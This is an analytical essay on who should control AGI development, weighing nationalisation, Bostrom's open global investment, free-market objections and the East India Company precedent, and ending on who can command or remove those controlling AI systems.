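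Two AGI projects could both be profitable even if training becomes very expensive. If each cost $500 billion and AGI earned $1.2 trillion in total, they could split the revenue equally and each make a profit of $100 billion. High costs alone therefore don't make a single project inevitable, though some people think training will become too expensive for more than one.

The debate is largely about whether concentrated power or AI with the wrong goals is the greater danger. Forethought put the chance of disaster from such AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 60% might accept a much greater concentration of power, if they also believed that merging the projects would reduce that chance.

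Several countries could also run a single project together, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the best form for one. Bostrom is more sceptical, because he thinks an international project could take too long to set up and would struggle to prevent spying by staff from nearly 200 countries. If the governments controlled the project jointly, the exclusion would cover it as it would an American one.

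### The case for state control

Journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October 2026, makes the most direct recent case for a takeover. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to "oligarchs". He finds it appalling that some AI researchers keep working on products they say could kill everyone. The public can't see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether these warnings are sincere or a way to impress investors.

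The comparison with weapons is partly right, because hardly anyone thinks a private company should own nuclear bombs. But bombs have no civilian customers, and a state that took over AI would also take over a tool that offices, schools and hospitals use. Nationalisation might not solve the secrecy problem, given how little Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Ackerman is less fair to Anthropic's draft bill, which he describes as permission to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. Fifty is the bill's threshold for blocking a model before release, and a company whose model hurt fewer people could still be sued.

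Support for state control also comes from inside the industry. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Sam Altman took questions about it on X. He admitted that the "optics don't look good", as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Asked about nationalisation, Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. In the same answer, he called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", according to Fox Business.

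Altman's reason was that he wanted elected governments to have priority over "unelected private companies", and he was "terrified" of AI companies that acted as if they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He had an obvious interest in sounding cooperative that weekend, and saying "might be better" did not amount to offering the government his company. But the argument doesn't depend on his motives, because citizens can vote out a president who misuses AI and have no vote on who runs OpenAI.

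This argument works best for people who can vote. An American government project would give no vote to the roughly 96% of the world's population who live outside the United States. The argument also assumes that elections stay fair, although AI that could replace officials and soldiers might make election results easier to ignore.

### Bostrom's alternative

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, prefers private companies with owners all over the world, an approach he calls "open global investment". In one version, a single American company develops AGI and sells shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can ban dangerous products, but promises not to seize it or tax it punitively.

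Bostrom argues that this would spread power more widely than nationalisation, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *s* of people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *s*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so for a national project that belonged equally to all of them it would be:

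1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Bostrom estimates the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, but the comparison covers only how widely people hold the shares, and control of the company depends on votes. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, and the model depends heavily on this happening.

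Under Bostrom's plan, widespread ownership is also meant to protect the company politically, by giving influential investors in many countries a financial reason to oppose nationalisation. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable to nationalisation than weapons makers because they will employ few people for their size and may be blamed for job losses. Futurism reported a similar warning from Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who said AI companies were inviting nationalisation if they expected to take white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

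His other protections are more troubling. The company could spread its data centres across several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys that let them shut down its American data centres if enough of them agreed. These measures would make a seizure harder, but they could also make it harder for the US government to stop the company if it became dangerous, because a ban is much less useful when many of the chips are abroad.

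Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. If there were only one, the government might help it buy its rivals or deny them chips. If that company came to produce most of the world's output, a forecast of private dominance would come true. Someone who liked Bostrom's model might therefore welcome a high forecast, as long as votes in the company were widely held.

### Free-market objections

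The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can't run an economy efficiently because the knowledge they need is scattered. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what the neighbourhood wants this week but might struggle to put it into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens this objection to state control, because it can turn much local knowledge into data that is easy to share and can process far more of that data than any human planner.

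Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and compares central with local ownership of the shops or equipment that the managers use. A number called λ measures how much more a manager's effort produces when headquarters directs everything together. Another, α, measures how much of the value of that effort the manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > 1 + 3α

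If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, central ownership does better once coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6. If the manager could achieve half, the multiplier has to exceed 2.5 to guarantee that result. Both cases assume that headquarters can get the managers' knowledge. When managers can't pass on what they know, local ownership always does better in the model, which is Hayek's point.

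AI that makes state planning more workable would also let private companies grow larger, because the headquarters doing the planning could be a ministry or a company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict bigger companies and more concentrated industries, and they add that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.

A state monopoly can know what its customers want and still serve them badly, because they can't go elsewhere. Better information therefore would not resolve the objection about incentives. That objection is strong against a single government project but weak against a government that controls one of several competing companies. It also applies to a private monopoly, so it is really an argument for competition.

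### The East India Company

Sometimes a company gives orders to the government. The closest historical case is the English East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 with a monopoly on England's trade with Asia. It won a decisive battle in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, who ran its affairs there, expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million, but the actual surplus was much smaller. By 1803 the company had an army of roughly 200,000 men, most of them Indian. It ruled tens of millions of people but never came close to producing half the world's output, so a forecast about shares of GWP would not have measured its power.

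The company used its money in British politics too. In 1695 Parliament found that the company had been paying large bribes to protect its monopoly. The Commons sent the company's former governor to the Tower of London and impeached one of the king's most senior ministers. From 1767 the company paid the government £400,000 a year and kept its Indian territories, which gave ministers a reason to leave it alone. In 1783 the Commons passed a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill. King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it and dismissed the government that had proposed it.

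Parliament nevertheless brought the company under control over 85 years, mainly through three acts.

| Act | What it did | Private under the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Named the first governor-general of Bengal and his council, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India | Yes |
| India Act, 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's government, army and revenue in India | Most likely not |
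| Government of India Act, 1858 | Transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown | No |

The 1773 act came after the company nearly ran out of money and needed a £1.4 million loan from the state. The act gave ministers information and a role in the first appointments, but the directors still set the company's policy.

The exclusion should remove the whole East India Company in 1784, which is 74 years before many people would say the British state took over. The 1784 act left the directors in charge of the trade and most appointments, so there is a case for excluding only the Indian government and counting the trading business as private until Parliament ended it in the 1830s. But the company bought much of what it traded with Indian taxes and would have struggled without them, so it falls under the rule for a company that can't survive without a division the state controls.

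None of these acts broke up the power held over people in Bengal. Control of the taxes and the army passed from company directors in London to government ministers there, and Indians could vote for neither.

A modern company that controlled its government would be hard to classify in a forecast. If its owner told ministers what to do, the company should still count as private, because the government would not be deciding its policies. But if the owner then became head of state, a literal reader might say that the government controlled the company and resolve the question as no. The forecast would then exclude the most complete form of private power. Question writers could prevent this by counting a company as private when its owners gained control of the government through the company.

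### Who gives the orders, and who can remove them

An analyst who sees a low forecast for private dominance should also ask, of whoever might dominate instead, who can command the AI systems and who can remove that person. Both questions apply equally well to companies and states.

| Case | Who can command the systems? | Who can remove that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, without his own votes |
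| OpenAI | Sam Altman, under the board | The board, which the non-profit foundation appoints |
| A US government project | The president, through officials | Voters at the next election, or Congress by impeachment, which needs two-thirds of the Senate |
| HUMAIN | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | The king |

A forecast of private dominance could fall from 6% to 2% only because a government takeover has become more likely. That drop is good news only if officials would be easier to restrain or remove than the company's leaders. This might be true if the government took over Meta, since Americans can at least vote against a president.

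The formal answer to the second question can be wrong. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back within five days because nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and OpenAI could not run without them. Once AI does most of a company's research, its staff will lose much of that power to keep or remove a leader. Soldiers and civil servants will lose much of theirs too once AI does most of their work.

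Removal also has to work in practice. A board or a Congress might dismiss someone who still holds the passwords to the data centres, or whose models follow nobody else's instructions. It is worth finding out how many people must approve a change to a model's training, and whether the systems would immediately follow a successor's instructions.
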